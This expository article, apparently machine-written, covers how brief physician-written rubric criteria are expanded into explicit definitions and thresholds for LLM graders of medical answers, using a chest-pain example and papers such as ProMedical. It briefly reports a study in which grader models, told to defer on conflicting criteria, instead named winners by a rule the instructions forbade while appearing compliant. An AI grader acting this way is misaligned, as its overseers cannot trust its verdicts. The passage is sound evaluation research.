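# Expanding brief expert rubrics into explicit scoring definitions for automated graders

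## What a brief expert criterion leaves to the grader

Language models answer large numbers of medical questions, and developers and researchers want to know how good the answers are. Free-text answers have no answer key, so physicians usually write a rubric, a set of statements that an answer either satisfies or does not. Because physicians cannot read every answer from every new model, a second language model applies the rubric. The statements tend to be short, such as "Tells the user to seek emergency care", and the grading model has to determine what they cover. Researchers are increasingly trying to settle this beforehand by expanding each statement into an explicit definition with a pass threshold and examples.

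### Rubrics, weights and verdicts

Rubrics come from schools. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of their use with language models, traces them to educational measurement, where a rubric turns an unspoken sense of quality into criteria that other people can apply. Each statement in a rubric is a criterion. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, define a rubric as a collection of pairs, a criterion and a weight, where the weight expresses importance and may be negative if the criterion describes something an answer should not do. The grader's decision on one criterion is a verdict. The score adds up the weights of the satisfied criteria, and in *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical test set, the sum is then divided by the highest total the positive criteria allow:

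score = (sum of weights of satisfied criteria) / (sum of positive weights)

Suppose a rubric gives 7 points for sending the user to emergency care, 3 for telling them to rest while they wait, and −5 for assuring them that the pain is muscular. An answer that gives the emergency advice and the false assurance scores (7 − 5)/10, or 0.2. If the grader decides that the emergency advice was too weak to count, the same answer scores −0.5, so the grader's reading of one phrase changes the score by 0.7.

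Rubrics differ in how they weight criteria and whether they allow partial credit. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) uses only positive weights and lets a criterion be partly satisfied. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 clinical cases, gives each case 30 unweighted yes-or-no criteria.

An automated grader, or LLM judge, is a language model that returns the verdicts. In ClinConsensus it receives the clinical case, the answer and one criterion, and it returns "true" or "false" with a short reason. It has no access to the physician. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) requires experts to write rubrics that the grader can apply using only the rubric's text and the answer, and it treats a criterion that rests on "implicit facts" as defective. A language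 model can supply much of the medical knowledge a physician leaves out, but it cannot determine how strict that particular physician meant to be.

### Why clinicians write briefly

Experts write brief criteria mostly because their time is expensive. The 20 clinicians who worked with Shah and colleagues spent 919 hours producing 3,108 accepted rubrics, or 17.7 minutes and about $29.50 per rubric. With a median of five criteria per rubric, that is under four minutes per criterion, including reading time. Zheng and colleagues put writing a case at 8 to 16 physician-hours and independent review at another 2 to 4. They also report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 set of 5,000 health conversations. Ten more minutes on each criterion would have added about 8,000 physician-hours.

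Grading by hand takes even more work, because it has to be repeated for every new model. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Mayo Clinic, describes one study in which physicians took around 10 minutes to evaluate a clinical summary and the automated grader took 22 seconds. In another, three clinicians needed 1,618 hours to check 13,290 statements. Few projects have the resources for both long criteria and human graders.

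Brevity also does little harm among colleagues. A physician who reads "seek emergency care" beside a case of chest pain knows that the patient may be having a heart attack and needs a heart tracing and a blood test for heart damage without delay. Training does not fill every gap, however. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies in which people graded medical answers and found that the names and definitions of the qualities they graded varied considerably, even for basic terms such as "accuracy". The panels mostly had five members or fewer, so an understanding shared within one panel may not be shared by others.

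One response is to have a language model write out the detail under instructions from experts, as *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does. Knowing what a short criterion leaves open makes it easier to judge how well this works.

### One criterion, three answers

The following constructed example will be used throughout. A 58-year-old tells a chatbot that they have had chest tightness since the morning and it is spreading to their left arm. The physician's criterion is "Tells the user to seek emergency care". Three models reply. The first advises the user to see a doctor today. The second says to call an ambulance if it gets worse. The third discusses muscle strain, reflux and anxiety for several paragraphs, then tells the user in its final line to call an ambulance now.

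Which of them pass? Each raises a different difficulty, and the case itself adds one more.

A brief criterion can leave the grader to interpret vague words. "See a doctor today" is urgent advice, but whether it is urgent enough depends on where emergency care begins, and "emergency care" has no sharp boundary. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) illustrates this kind of vagueness with "tall", a word everyone understands even though there is no height at which a person becomes tall. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a sharper scale, sorting medical cases into four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, and go to the emergency department now. "See a doctor today" falls between the last two. Even with this scale, the study's emergency physicians could choose a label on the border between neighbouring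 levels when both were defensible.

Answers of this kind are common. When Linzmayer and colleagues had 12 models reply in ordinary conversation to cases with one clear level of urgency, 14% to 36% of the replies, depending on the model, conveyed less urgency than the case called for. A grader of emergency advice will therefore often have to score borderline answers.

A word in a criterion can have two meanings. Whether "Call an ambulance if it gets worse" meets a criterion can depend on what the criterion means by "tells". It could mean that the answer must instruct the user to get emergency help now, or only that the instruction must appear, with or without a condition. Someone has to choose between these meanings, and drawing a finer line along a scale of urgency would not help. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore treat ambiguous wording and borderline cases as separate problems, and add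 that a definition which settles the meaning can still leave borderline cases unsettled.

The same thing happens outside medicine. In a worked example in *RubricCraft* (2026), a user asks for a new column in one sheet of a workbook, and a criterion requires that no other sheet be modified. One attempt restyles another sheet. The criterion leaves unclear whether restyling counts as modifying, so two judges could reach different verdicts on the same workbook.

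Physicians have this problem too. Zheng and colleagues describe a case close to the constructed one, in which a patient has long-standing diabetes, chest tightness on exertion and near-fainting. One model's answer covered the right topics in general terms. Two groups of physicians graded it against the same criteria. Neither group misunderstood the medicine, but they disagreed, largely over whether implicit or general advice satisfied a criterion that asked for something specific, such as when the patient should seek emergency help.

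**Unstated exceptions.** The reply that mentions the ambulance in its last line tells the user to seek emergency care, so it passes the criterion as worded. A physician might still fail it, because a frightened person may stop reading at "muscle strain". The physician would then be applying an unwritten exception, that a reply fails if the reader is likely to miss the advice.

The exception may not belong in this criterion. Zheng and colleagues gave their physicians a bank of 73 general criteria to draw on, with separate criteria for whether emergency advice is worded urgently enough, whether warning symptoms come at the start of the response, and whether the referral is free of distracting detail. If a rubric includes these, a grader who also fails buried advice under "tells the user to seek emergency care" penalizes the same fault twice. A grader that sees one criterion at a time cannot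 know whether the rubric includes the others.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) suggests that a grader will fill a gap in its instructions with a rule of its own, and will do so consistently enough to look as if it were following instructions. The study gave six open-weight models pairs of answers scored on five yes-or-no criteria. The models were told to name a winner only if one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on some, and to defer if the criteria conflicted. They made no errors on the clear cases, but on 1,345 conflicting pairs they named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. Of these unsupported choices, 577 stayed the same when the order of the answers changed, and all 577 went to the answer that won on more criteria, a method the instructions had ruled out. The experiment tested conflicts between criteria, using models without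 extended reasoning, so it applies to a single short criterion only by analogy.

**Missing facts about the patient.** The 58-year-old does not say whether the tightness is present now, or whether a cardiologist has already diagnosed angina and left a plan for attacks. A physician who imagines a first episode may judge the conditional advice differently from one who imagines a known heart patient. Sometimes an answer should give conditional advice. When key information is missing, the bank in ClinConsensus credits an answer that asks for it or explains what to do in each scenario.

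This gap lies in the case rather than the criterion, and it appears to matter. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) compared conversations that other physicians had tagged for different kinds of uncertainty. Where context was missing or the phrasing was ambiguous, the odds that two physicians would split on a verdict were 2.55 times those for conversations with no uncertainty. Where the only uncertainty was genuine medical doubt, the odds were no different (odds ratio 1.01). The tags explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it has other sources. But the result shows a limit to improving a criterion's wording, since rewriting "seek emergency care" cannot tell the grader whether the patient has known angina.

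Reading a rubric closely is a poor way to find these gaps. Aich and colleagues planted known defects in 60 expert rubrics, one kind at a time, and asked a frontier model to name the defect. The model was right 56.7% of the time and recognised undamaged rubrics only 18% of the time. It missed all 60 rubrics whose criteria called for a factual check without supplying anything to check against. Gaps tend to show up when someone applies the criterion to real answers that differ, as the three replies above do.

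### Agreement among graders and agreement with experts

Two graders who fill the gaps in a brief criterion differently will return different verdicts. Inter-rater reliability measures how closely graders agree when they score the same answers independently. Agreement with experts measures how closely a grader's verdicts match those of the clinicians whose judgment the rubric is meant to capture.

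The simplest measure of either is the share of identical verdicts, but that share flatters graders who pass nearly everything, since they will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Take 100 answers and two graders:

| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A passes | 60 | 10 |
| Grader A fails | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 answers, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each passes 70 and fails 30. If they handed out verdicts at random at those rates, both would pass an answer with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both would fail it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which makes chance agreement 0.58. Kappa is the part of the possible improvement over chance that the graders achieved:

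kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction for chance can lower the score more than this. When Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort HealthBench criteria into types, observed agreement was again 0.80, but one type was so common that chance agreement reached 0.65, and kappa (in a version for several raters) was about 0.43.

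Four other statistics recur in this literature. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction for any number of graders and can penalize small disagreements less than large ones. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the graders. Kendall's tau compares two rankings by counting the pairs they put in the same order against the pairs they reverse, and runs from −1 to +1. Macro F1 treats one party's verdicts as correct, computes an accuracy score (F1) separately for "met" and "not met", and averages the two, so a grader gains little by passing everything. It is about 0.76 for the table above. In the diabetes case, macro F1 between the two physician groups was 0.253 for the answer that spoke in general terms and 0.921 for another model's answer to the same patient.

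These numbers measure agreement between graders, not whether the graders are right. Suppose 100 models reply to the 58-year-old. Fifty say to call an ambulance now, 30 say to see a doctor today, and 20 give no advice about care. Two automated graders both take "emergency care" to include a same-day appointment, so they pass the same 80 answers and fail the same 20, and kappa is 1. The physician who wrote the criterion meant an ambulance or the emergency department, now, and would pass only 50, so both graders wrongly passed the same 30 answers.

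Reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient, a long-standing principle of measurement theory that Aich and colleagues repeat. Graders who contradict each other cannot all match the expert, but consistent graders may also fail to match the expert because they share a misreading, which language models have many opportunities to do. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that convergence among models can be more worrying than disagreement, because it makes a contestable reading look like the only one. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports on clarified rubrics that raised consensus among graders without raising their agreement with humans.

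In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two of three human raters gave a pair of chatbot answers the top mark for accuracy, but all five automated graders chose "Partially accurate". The three graders that gave reasons identified the same false claim in each answer, for instance that an SD card needs no power supply. The graders seem to have detected errors that the two raters missed. Agreement with experts therefore measures fidelity to the experts, who can be wrong about facts. Fidelity is still the rubric's purpose for a criterion like "tells the user to seek emergency care", where the open question is what the physician wanted to require.

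The grader should therefore be checked against the physicians' own verdicts, and an overall figure is too coarse for this. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating a grader separately on every criterion, and cites a comparison in which the best of five automated graders reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* points out, however, that a grader can agree with a human even where the rubric does not settle the verdict. For example, a grader may fail "see a doctor today", as the physician would, because of a tendency that the seven-word criterion does not require, and a different model given the same criterion may not have that tendency.

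## Operational definitions and how they are written

An operational definition states what someone must do or observe before a term applies. To make "tells the user to seek emergency care" operational, a rubric writer might specify that the answer must tell the user to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department now. A grader can then check for that instruction without having to interpret how urgent "emergency care" must be.

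### Bridgman's measuring rod

Operational definitions come from physics. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) used length as his example. To find the length of a house lot, someone lays a rod along it, marks where the rod ends, moves the rod up to the mark and repeats, counting as they go. Bridgman held that "length" means only this procedure, and that a concept is "synonymous with a corresponding set of operations". His laboratory work gave him reason to think so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts that he created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. All the known gauges broke down at those pressures, and he could not say what pressure he had reached until he found new ways to measure it.

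If a concept is its procedure, then two different procedures define two concepts, and Bridgman thought that strictly each should have its own name. Suppose one grader passes an answer only if it tells the user to get emergency care now, while another also accepts a same-day appointment. On Bridgman's view, the two graders measure different things under one name. He was willing to keep a single name if two procedures gave the same results wherever both applied, but these graders give different results for "see a doctor today".

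Bridgman also considered how much detail a definition needs. He wrote that a full account of measuring with a rod would fill a large treatise, since temperature, gravity and magnetism can all distort the rod. Physicists leave most of this out because they have found that it makes no difference to the result, though they may have to put some of it back when their instruments improve. A rubric definition can likewise ignore whether an answer says "ambulance" or gives the emergency number, since that will rarely change a physician's verdict, but it has to settle whether the answer says "now" or "if it gets worse", which may well change the verdict.

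The less interpretation a definition's terms require, the more operational it is. A rubric can never be as operational as a measuring rod, because the grader applies it by reading and its definitions are made of words. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a detailed rubric that OpenAI wrote to detect political bias in ChatGPT. It relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "valid justification", which different political traditions understand differently, so the grading model still has to interpret them. The phrase "Call an ambulance now" requires much less interpretation.

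According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers and psychologists now commonly regard operationalism as an extreme and outmoded theory of meaning, and Bridgman himself probably never intended a general theory. Rubric writers only need the habit of stating what to look for. But one difficulty with the theory also applies to rubrics. If a concept is nothing more than a procedure, the procedure can never be a wrong measure of the concept.

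### A sign of the condition, or the condition itself

Psychiatrists have argued over this difficulty for decades. In 1980 the third edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, or DSM, introduced operational criteria for diagnosing disorders. In *DSM disorders and their criteria*, Kendler (2017) calls such criteria constitutive if having the disorder just means meeting them, and indexical if they are fallible signs of a disorder that exists apart from them. Kendler traces the constitutive view to operationalism and rejects it, partly because psychiatrists accept that applying the criteria can lead to misdiagnosis, which would be impossible if the disorder consisted only of meeting them. The committees that revise the manual also assume that the criteria can be wrong about the disorder.

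The difference between an illness and the criteria used to diagnose it is easier to see with heart attacks than with depression. Kendler's *The Phenomenology of Major Depression* (2016) describes early World Health Organization criteria for a definite heart attack: chest pain for more than 20 minutes, changes across a series of heart tracings, and a rise and fall in certain blood markers. Nobody thinks that a heart attack consists of meeting these criteria, and doctors can check the criteria against images of the coronary arteries. Depression has no comparable test, so its criteria are easier to mistake for the illness.

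To learn what the DSM criteria for major depression omit, Kendler read 19 psychiatry textbooks published between 1899 and 1956. The textbooks describe 18 kinds of symptoms and signs of depression. The criteria cover ten of them well, two partly and five not at all (the remaining one appears in a separate list for melancholia). For instance, twelve of the textbooks describe patients who feel that they or the world around them have become unreal, which the criteria do not include. The manual's developers preferred signs that require little inference, because clinicians rate them more reliably, and a sense of unreality is subtle and slow to assess. Kendler still considers the benefits of operational criteria immense, but he objects that clinicians, teachers and researchers have stopped looking beyond them.

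An expanded rubric can be understood as indexical or constitutive. On the indexical view, the definition is a hypothesis about which answers the physician would pass. If the answer "see a doctor today" fails under the definition but the physician would have passed it, the definition is wrong and someone should correct it. On the constitutive view, the definition replaces the physician's judgment. An answer passes if it satisfies the text, so the only thing left to check is whether graders apply the text consistently.

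Shah and colleagues applied the indexical view in their method for evaluating AI-written clinical notes. Before writing a rubric, each clinician compared three to five notes on the same encounter and chose the best and the worst. An automated grader then used the clinician's rubric to score each of those two notes three times. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest score. Just over half of the 5,797 rubrics passed, so a rubric that a clinician considers finished can easily fail to reproduce the clinician's own choice when a model applies it.

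The same check would work on an expanded rubric, but it is coarse. It tests the rubric as a whole, and the two notes tend to be far apart. On the rubrics in use, the median gap between them was about 83 points out of 100. A rubric could pass comfortably and still misjudge a borderline answer such as "call an ambulance if it gets worse". As a simpler precaution, *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of guidelines for documenting automated graders, recommends recording the concept, the criteria chosen to measure it and the limits of those criteria, since any such measure is a proxy and may miss part of the concept.

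Sometimes there is no earlier intention to recover. The physician who wrote "tells the user to seek emergency care" may never have thought about conditional advice, and may only form a view on seeing a draft definition. The definition then helps settle what the criterion means. Medicine has precedents for this. Doctors, for example, both define and diagnose migraine by the number, length and character of the attacks. But a definition gains this authority only if the physician sees and accepts it, preferably along with some of the answers that pass and fail under it. Until then, a threshold that a language model writes on the physician's behalf is a guess, however precise its wording.

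### How ProMedical writes and expands its rubrics

In April 2026, Geng and colleagues at Xunfei Healthcare Technology in China published ProMedical, a collection of data, rubrics and models for training and evaluating medical AI. One of its prompts is used solely to expand short criteria into long ones.

Each medical question has a three-part rubric. Proficiency criteria cover what a competent answer needs, mainly accuracy and completeness. Their weights add up to 1, and most are between 0.02 and 0.05. Excellence criteria give bonus points for qualities such as empathy. Safety criteria describe serious faults, such as dangerous advice or invented facts. When the system compares two answers, the one with fewer safety violations wins. If they tie on safety, the system compares their proficiency scores, and if those also tie, it compares their bonus points. An answer with a proficiency score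 of 0.60 and no violations therefore beats one with a score of 0.95 and one violation.

For training, the developers need one number per answer, so they combine the three parts:

reward = clip(P + αE, 0, 1 + β) − λV

P is the proficiency score, E the number of bonus criteria met and V the number of safety violations. The factor α, which is below 1, sets the value of each bonus point. The clip keeps the first term between 0 and 1 + β, where β is the most that bonuses can add to a perfect proficiency score. The penalty λ is at least 1 + β. If β is 0.2 and λ is 1.2, an answer with perfect proficiency, every bonus and one violation receives at most 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, so quality cannot make up for a violation. When violating a single criterion can reduce the score to zero, a small change in that criterion's wording can decide the result for the whole answer.

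Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, drafts the rubrics from expert-written instructions and a set of worked examples. Medical professionals then review a batch of 500 drafts and correct factual errors and omissions. In one case they changed a draft safety criterion that had penalized an answer for including a statement that it came from an AI. The corrected rubrics join the examples for the next batch, and the cycle repeats.

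Geng and colleagues use a separate prompt to expand the rubrics. They ask a language model to act as a medical rubric designer and turn an "Expert Rubric" into a "Model Rubric" that has the same structure but adds definitions, decision thresholds and examples. The model must set explicit boundaries, and the prompt includes a pattern for writing them, in which a response "MUST explicitly mention" some stated content to receive "Adheres". Geng and colleagues do not explain when in the pipeline they run this prompt or whether physicians reviewed the expanded text.

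The prompt's stated purpose is high inter-rater reliability, and it contains no instruction to preserve which answers the expert would pass. Its only input is the rubric, so the model has no sample answers or expert verdicts to work from. The model can make a boundary explicit, but it has to infer from the short criterion where that boundary should lie.

Finally, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, grades the answers. For each criterion, it returns "Adheres", "Partially Adheres" or "Does Not Adhere", with a justification. For safety criteria, the labels are inverted, so "Adheres" means the answer committed the fault.

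### The chest-pain criterion, expanded

Here is how the criterion for the 58-year-old with chest tightness might look after such an expansion, as a constructed example using ProMedical's three verdicts:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Expert rubric | Tells the user to seek emergency care. |
| Definition | "Emergency care" means an ambulance or a hospital emergency department. "Tells" means that the answer instructs the user to get this care now. |
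| Adheres | The answer MUST explicitly instruct the user to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department now, without attaching a condition. |
| Partially adheres | The answer mentions an ambulance or emergency department but makes the instruction depend on a condition, such as worsening pain. |
| Does not adhere | The answer does not mention emergency care, or recommends only an appointment with a doctor, however soon. |
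| Examples | "Call an ambulance now": adheres. "Call an ambulance if it gets worse": partially adheres. "See a doctor today": does not adhere. |

The three replies are now easy to grade, and two careful graders would probably agree on all of them. "See a doctor today" does not adhere, the conditional advice partially adheres, and the reply that mentions the ambulance only in its last line adheres.

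The physician wrote only seven words, though, and the expansion adds several decisions that are not in them. It excludes same-day appointments. It adds an intermediate verdict, although the physician may have wanted a plain yes or no. It gives some credit for conditional advice, when a physician worried about a heart attack might give none. It also doesn't specify where in the answer the instruction must appear, so the reply with the buried advice passes, although the physician might have failed it.

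Another model could follow the same prompt and define emergency care as "in-person medical assessment the same day". This version would also have a definition, a threshold and examples, and graders could apply it just as consistently, but a reply of "see a doctor today" would pass. Bridgman would call the two versions different concepts. The prompt gives no way to choose between them, but a physician could choose by grading one reply.

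### What ProMedical's figures measure

Geng and colleagues report three encouraging figures, each from a different comparison. Experts passed 96.40% of the generated rubrics under what the paper describes as strict evaluation. This figure measures acceptance, and a physician can find a draft reasonable without endorsing every distinction it makes. For example, a physician who would have written "seek emergency care" might approve a version that requires the word "now", and might equally have approved one that did not.

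The second figure, 93.2%, is the rate at which GPT-4.1's verdicts agreed with those of human experts. Geng and colleagues traced many of the grader's early errors to permissive or ambiguous standards, and put it through the same cycle of correction as the rubrics. The figure is not corrected for chance agreement. With only two possible verdicts, it would correspond to a kappa of about 0.86 if GPT-4.1 and the experts each said "adheres" half the time, and about 0.73 if each said it 85% of the time.

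The third is a weighted kappa of 0.88 between physicians. The weighting penalizes a small disagreement, such as "adheres" versus "partially adheres", less than a complete contradiction. The physicians came from a panel of ten, each with at least five years of clinical practice. They assessed answers for a test set of 795 questions without seeing each other's verdicts. When two disagreed about which answer was better, a third, senior physician decided the case. Each case took about half an hour.

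A kappa of 0.88 is high and is good evidence that trained people can apply these rubrics consistently. It is weaker evidence that the rubrics match what physicians want, because the physicians checked every answer against the written rubric. If the rubric defines a same-day appointment as non-adherent, a conscientious physician will mark it that way even if they would have accepted it themselves. The 93.2% figure has the same limitation to the extent that the experts behind it also followed the written rubric.

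Agreement also varied with the type of criterion. When Geng and colleagues compared other models' verdicts with the physicians' labels on the test set, GPT-5 matched 91.5% of the labels on proficiency and 90.9% on excellence, but only 76.5% on safety. Gemini 3 Pro matched 89.8% on proficiency and 64.1% on safety. Both general-purpose models did worst on the safety criteria, which carry a veto. The inverted labels may have contributed, but the experiment did not separate their effect from the difficulty of judging safety.

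None of these figures compares a brief criterion with its expanded version. That would require having the same grader score the same answers with each version, then checking both sets of verdicts against those of physicians who judged the answers without seeing the expansion. Geng and colleagues did not run this experiment.

The paper reports an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a system to measure its contribution. It tested the reward model, a smaller model trained to judge answers so that its scores can guide the training of other models. The full version is given a question, an answer and a specific criterion, and it picks the better of two answers 88.50% of the time. A version that gives each answer one overall score, without criteria, does so 83.15% of the time. The 5.35-point drop suggests that criteria help the reward model. The ablation doesn't test whether long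 criteria work better than short ones, because the weaker version had neither. The numbers may also be unreliable, because the paper gives 88.50% as the full model's overall accuracy on pairs in the ablation but as its accuracy on safety criteria in the main results.

Another of the paper's experiments comes a little closer to testing whether the added definitions help. Geng and colleagues relabelled an existing set of medical answer pairs with rubrics from three methods and trained a model on each set of labels. In the most detailed setting, ProMedical's rubrics led to 83.60% accuracy, against 81.32% for Rubrics as Rewards and 81.63% for InfiMed-ORBIT, two earlier methods for generating rubrics. ProMedical's rubrics were also about five times as long, at roughly 3,900 tokens (word fragments) each. But the methods also produce different criteria, so the two-point advantage could come from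 covering more of what matters in an answer. It would take a comparison with the criteria held fixed to show whether the definitions had helped.

### Expanding a criterion and generating one

Expansion makes a criterion chosen by an expert more explicit, while generation produces the criteria themselves from the medical case. Both end in a detailed rubric written by a model, but evidence about one may not apply to the other because they go wrong in different ways. An expansion can change what counts as passing on a point that the expert considered important. A generated rubric can miss that point or include one that no expert would have raised.

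*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) defines two measures for errors of the second kind. A scoring function rates how similar each generated criterion is to each physician-written one, and a cutoff determines what counts as a match. The missed share is the fraction of physician-written criteria with no match among the generated ones, and the invented share is the fraction of generated criteria with no match among the physicians'. If physicians wrote five criteria and four have a match, the missed share is 1/5. If the model wrote eight and five have a match, the invented share is 3/8. An "invented" criterion may still be a good one that the physicians overlooked.

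Dhole found that rubrics written by Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, matched HealthBench's physician-written ones poorly when the model was given only the conversation, and better when it was also given rubrics from similar conversations. These measures would be of little use for judging an expansion, however, because "Tells the user to get medical care within a day" might well count as a match for "tells the user to seek emergency care". A rubric could therefore match every physician-written criterion, add no others, and still pass the wrong answers.

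Shah and colleagues also tested generation, giving OpenAI's o3 the same case material as the clinicians and having it write its own rubrics. They then used both kinds of rubric to rank ten notes per case. For the first four versions of the note-writing system, two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other more than a clinician's did with the model's. For later versions the order reversed, with Kendall's tau at 0.42–0.46 between clinician and model and 0.38–0.43 between clinicians. By then the median note scored about 95%, which left little difference in quality to rank, and Shah and colleagues attribute the convergence partly to this. The result helps in deciding whether a model can write rubrics, but none of the model's rubrics expanded a clinician's.

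In *LiveMedBench*, a model converts a physician's reply to a real patient into criteria, so the expert supplies an answer but never says which parts of it are essential. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) condenses criteria instead of expanding them, combining similar HealthBench criteria into 29 general ones. For example, a criterion about invented patient details and another about invented laboratory results can merge into a single rule against unsupported information. The general rules are easier to reuse, but they omit case details that the physicians had included.

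*PReMISE* (2026) is closer to expansion because it rewrites existing criteria, using a fixed list of repairs. One repair adds a condition for when a criterion applies, so that a criterion about executable code depends on whether the user requested any. Another splits "helpful, accurate, and safe" into three criteria. A third caps the total score if the answer fails on correctness, so that other strengths cannot make up for the failure. A reviewer can see which repair produced a change and ask the expert about that change alone. ProMedical's prompt is more flexible because it lets the model add any definition or threshold, but this gives the reviewer more to check.

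In ProMedical, a model drafts the rubrics, physicians correct them, and the expansion prompt then describes the result as concise expert criteria. An "Expert Rubric" may therefore contain choices that a physician approved but did not come up with, and the expansion adds more. If a grader using the final text fails an answer that a physician would pass, finding the cause means comparing the draft, the corrected version and the expansion.

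## Decision thresholds and minimum-content conditions

A rubric writer who has defined "emergency care" still has to specify how good an answer must be to pass. The decision threshold is the point at which the verdict changes. Writers usually set it by choosing a cut-point on a scale from worse to better answers, or by listing content that an answer must contain.

### One cut-point or two

The 58-year-old with chest tightness could receive any of five replies, in rising order of urgency: no advice about care, "see a doctor this month", "see a doctor today", "call an ambulance if it gets worse" and "call an ambulance now". A pass-or-fail criterion must specify the least urgent reply that passes. Setting the threshold at "call an ambulance now" passes only that unconditional instruction, while setting it at "see a doctor today" also passes the same-day appointment and the conditional ambulance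 advice.

A scale with three verdicts needs two cut-points. In the expanded criterion for this case, "partially adheres" begins at "call an ambulance if it gets worse" and "adheres" begins at "call an ambulance now". The second cut-point gives graders another boundary to disagree about, but it also makes some disagreements smaller, because two graders who differ over the conditional advice may now be one step apart instead of at opposite ends of the scale.

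The replies need an agreed order, and a physician could dispute this one, which ranks the conditional advice above the same-day appointment. The appointment gets the patient examined whatever happens, whereas the conditional advice leaves the patient at home if the pain stays the same. If a physician would give partial credit to the appointment and none to the conditional advice, moving the cut-points on the original scale will never reproduce that physician's verdicts, because the physician orders the replies differently.

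### What a partial verdict is worth

A weighted score needs a number for each verdict. Geng and colleagues calculate ProMedical's proficiency score by multiplying each criterion's weight w by a value v for the verdict and adding up the results:

P = sum of (w × v)

The natural choice is 1 for "adheres" and 0 for "does not adhere". The main text of the paper does not give a value for "partially adheres", and that value can decide which of two answers wins. Suppose answer A adheres to criteria with a combined weight of 0.60 and fails the rest. Answer B adheres to 0.40, partially adheres to 0.50 and fails 0.10. A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.40 + 0.50v:

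| Value of a partial verdict | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.525 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

B wins if v is above 0.4. ProMedical compares proficiency scores whenever two answers tie on safety, so anyone reproducing its rankings has to know v.

Half credit is a common choice for partly met requirements. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, Baek, Hur and Kim (2026) had language models score each required element of diabetes treatment advice 0 if it was absent or contradicted, 1 if it was partly addressed and 2 if it was fully addressed. They divided the total by the highest possible total, so a partly addressed element earned half credit. This rule is explicit, but how much credit a partial answer deserves is still a medical judgment. For example, a physician who fears a heart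 attack may think that "call an ambulance if it gets worse" should earn none.

Partial verdicts cause more trouble on ProMedical's safety criteria. Each criterion adds either zero or one to the count of violations, so someone has to decide whether a partial verdict counts as a violation. With a penalty of 1.2 per violation, an answer with a proficiency score of 0.90, no bonuses and one partial safety verdict gets a reward of 0.90 if the verdict does not count as a violation and −0.30 if it does.

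### Four ways to require content

A minimum-content condition replaces the scale with a checklist. For the chest-pain case, a physician might list four elements: call an ambulance or go to an emergency department now; this could be a heart attack; stop and rest; do not drive yourself. The table applies four kinds of rule to the earlier reply that mentions the ambulance only in its last line and to a new reply: "This could be a heart attack. Rest, and see a doctor today."

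| Rule | Condition for passing | Ambulance in the last line | "Rest, and see a doctor today" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One required statement | Tells the user to get emergency care now | Passes | Fails |
| All of several | Contains all four elements | Fails | Fails |
| Any k of n | Contains at least two of the four | Fails | Passes |
| Required content with an exception | Tells the user to get emergency care now, unless the instruction first appears after the opening paragraph | Fails | Fails |

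The "any two of four" rule gives the worst result here because it passes a reply that never sends the user to emergency care. Such rules treat the elements as interchangeable, which is reasonable for items such as examples of warning symptoms but dangerous when one item matters more than the rest. The writer can fix this by requiring the emergency instruction and any one of the other three elements.

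Exceptions come closest to the way a physician would judge the buried instruction, but each one needs its own definition. "After the opening paragraph" would fail a reply that opens with one sympathetic sentence, starts a new paragraph and then says to call an ambulance. Some exceptions also depend on facts a grader cannot find out. In the bank of general criteria that Zheng and colleagues gave their physicians, the one about regional disease patterns does not apply if several physicians agree that the case needs no such background, but a language model grading alone has no physicians to consult.

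A rule that works for one patient can also be wrong for another. ClinConsensus includes a 62-year-old man with high blood pressure whose chest pain and sweating at night went away on their own. Under the rubric for his case, the answer should use urgent language but also specify when he should call for emergency help, for instance if the symptoms return. The rule from the 58-year-old's case accepts only an instruction "without attaching a condition", so copying it here could penalize an answer for including the advice the physicians wanted about when to call.

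### Why "all of" rules fail good answers

Requiring several elements looks safe when nearly every good answer contains each of them. Suppose that each of four required elements appears in 90% of the answers that experts accept, and that the omissions are independent. The share of these answers that contain all four is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

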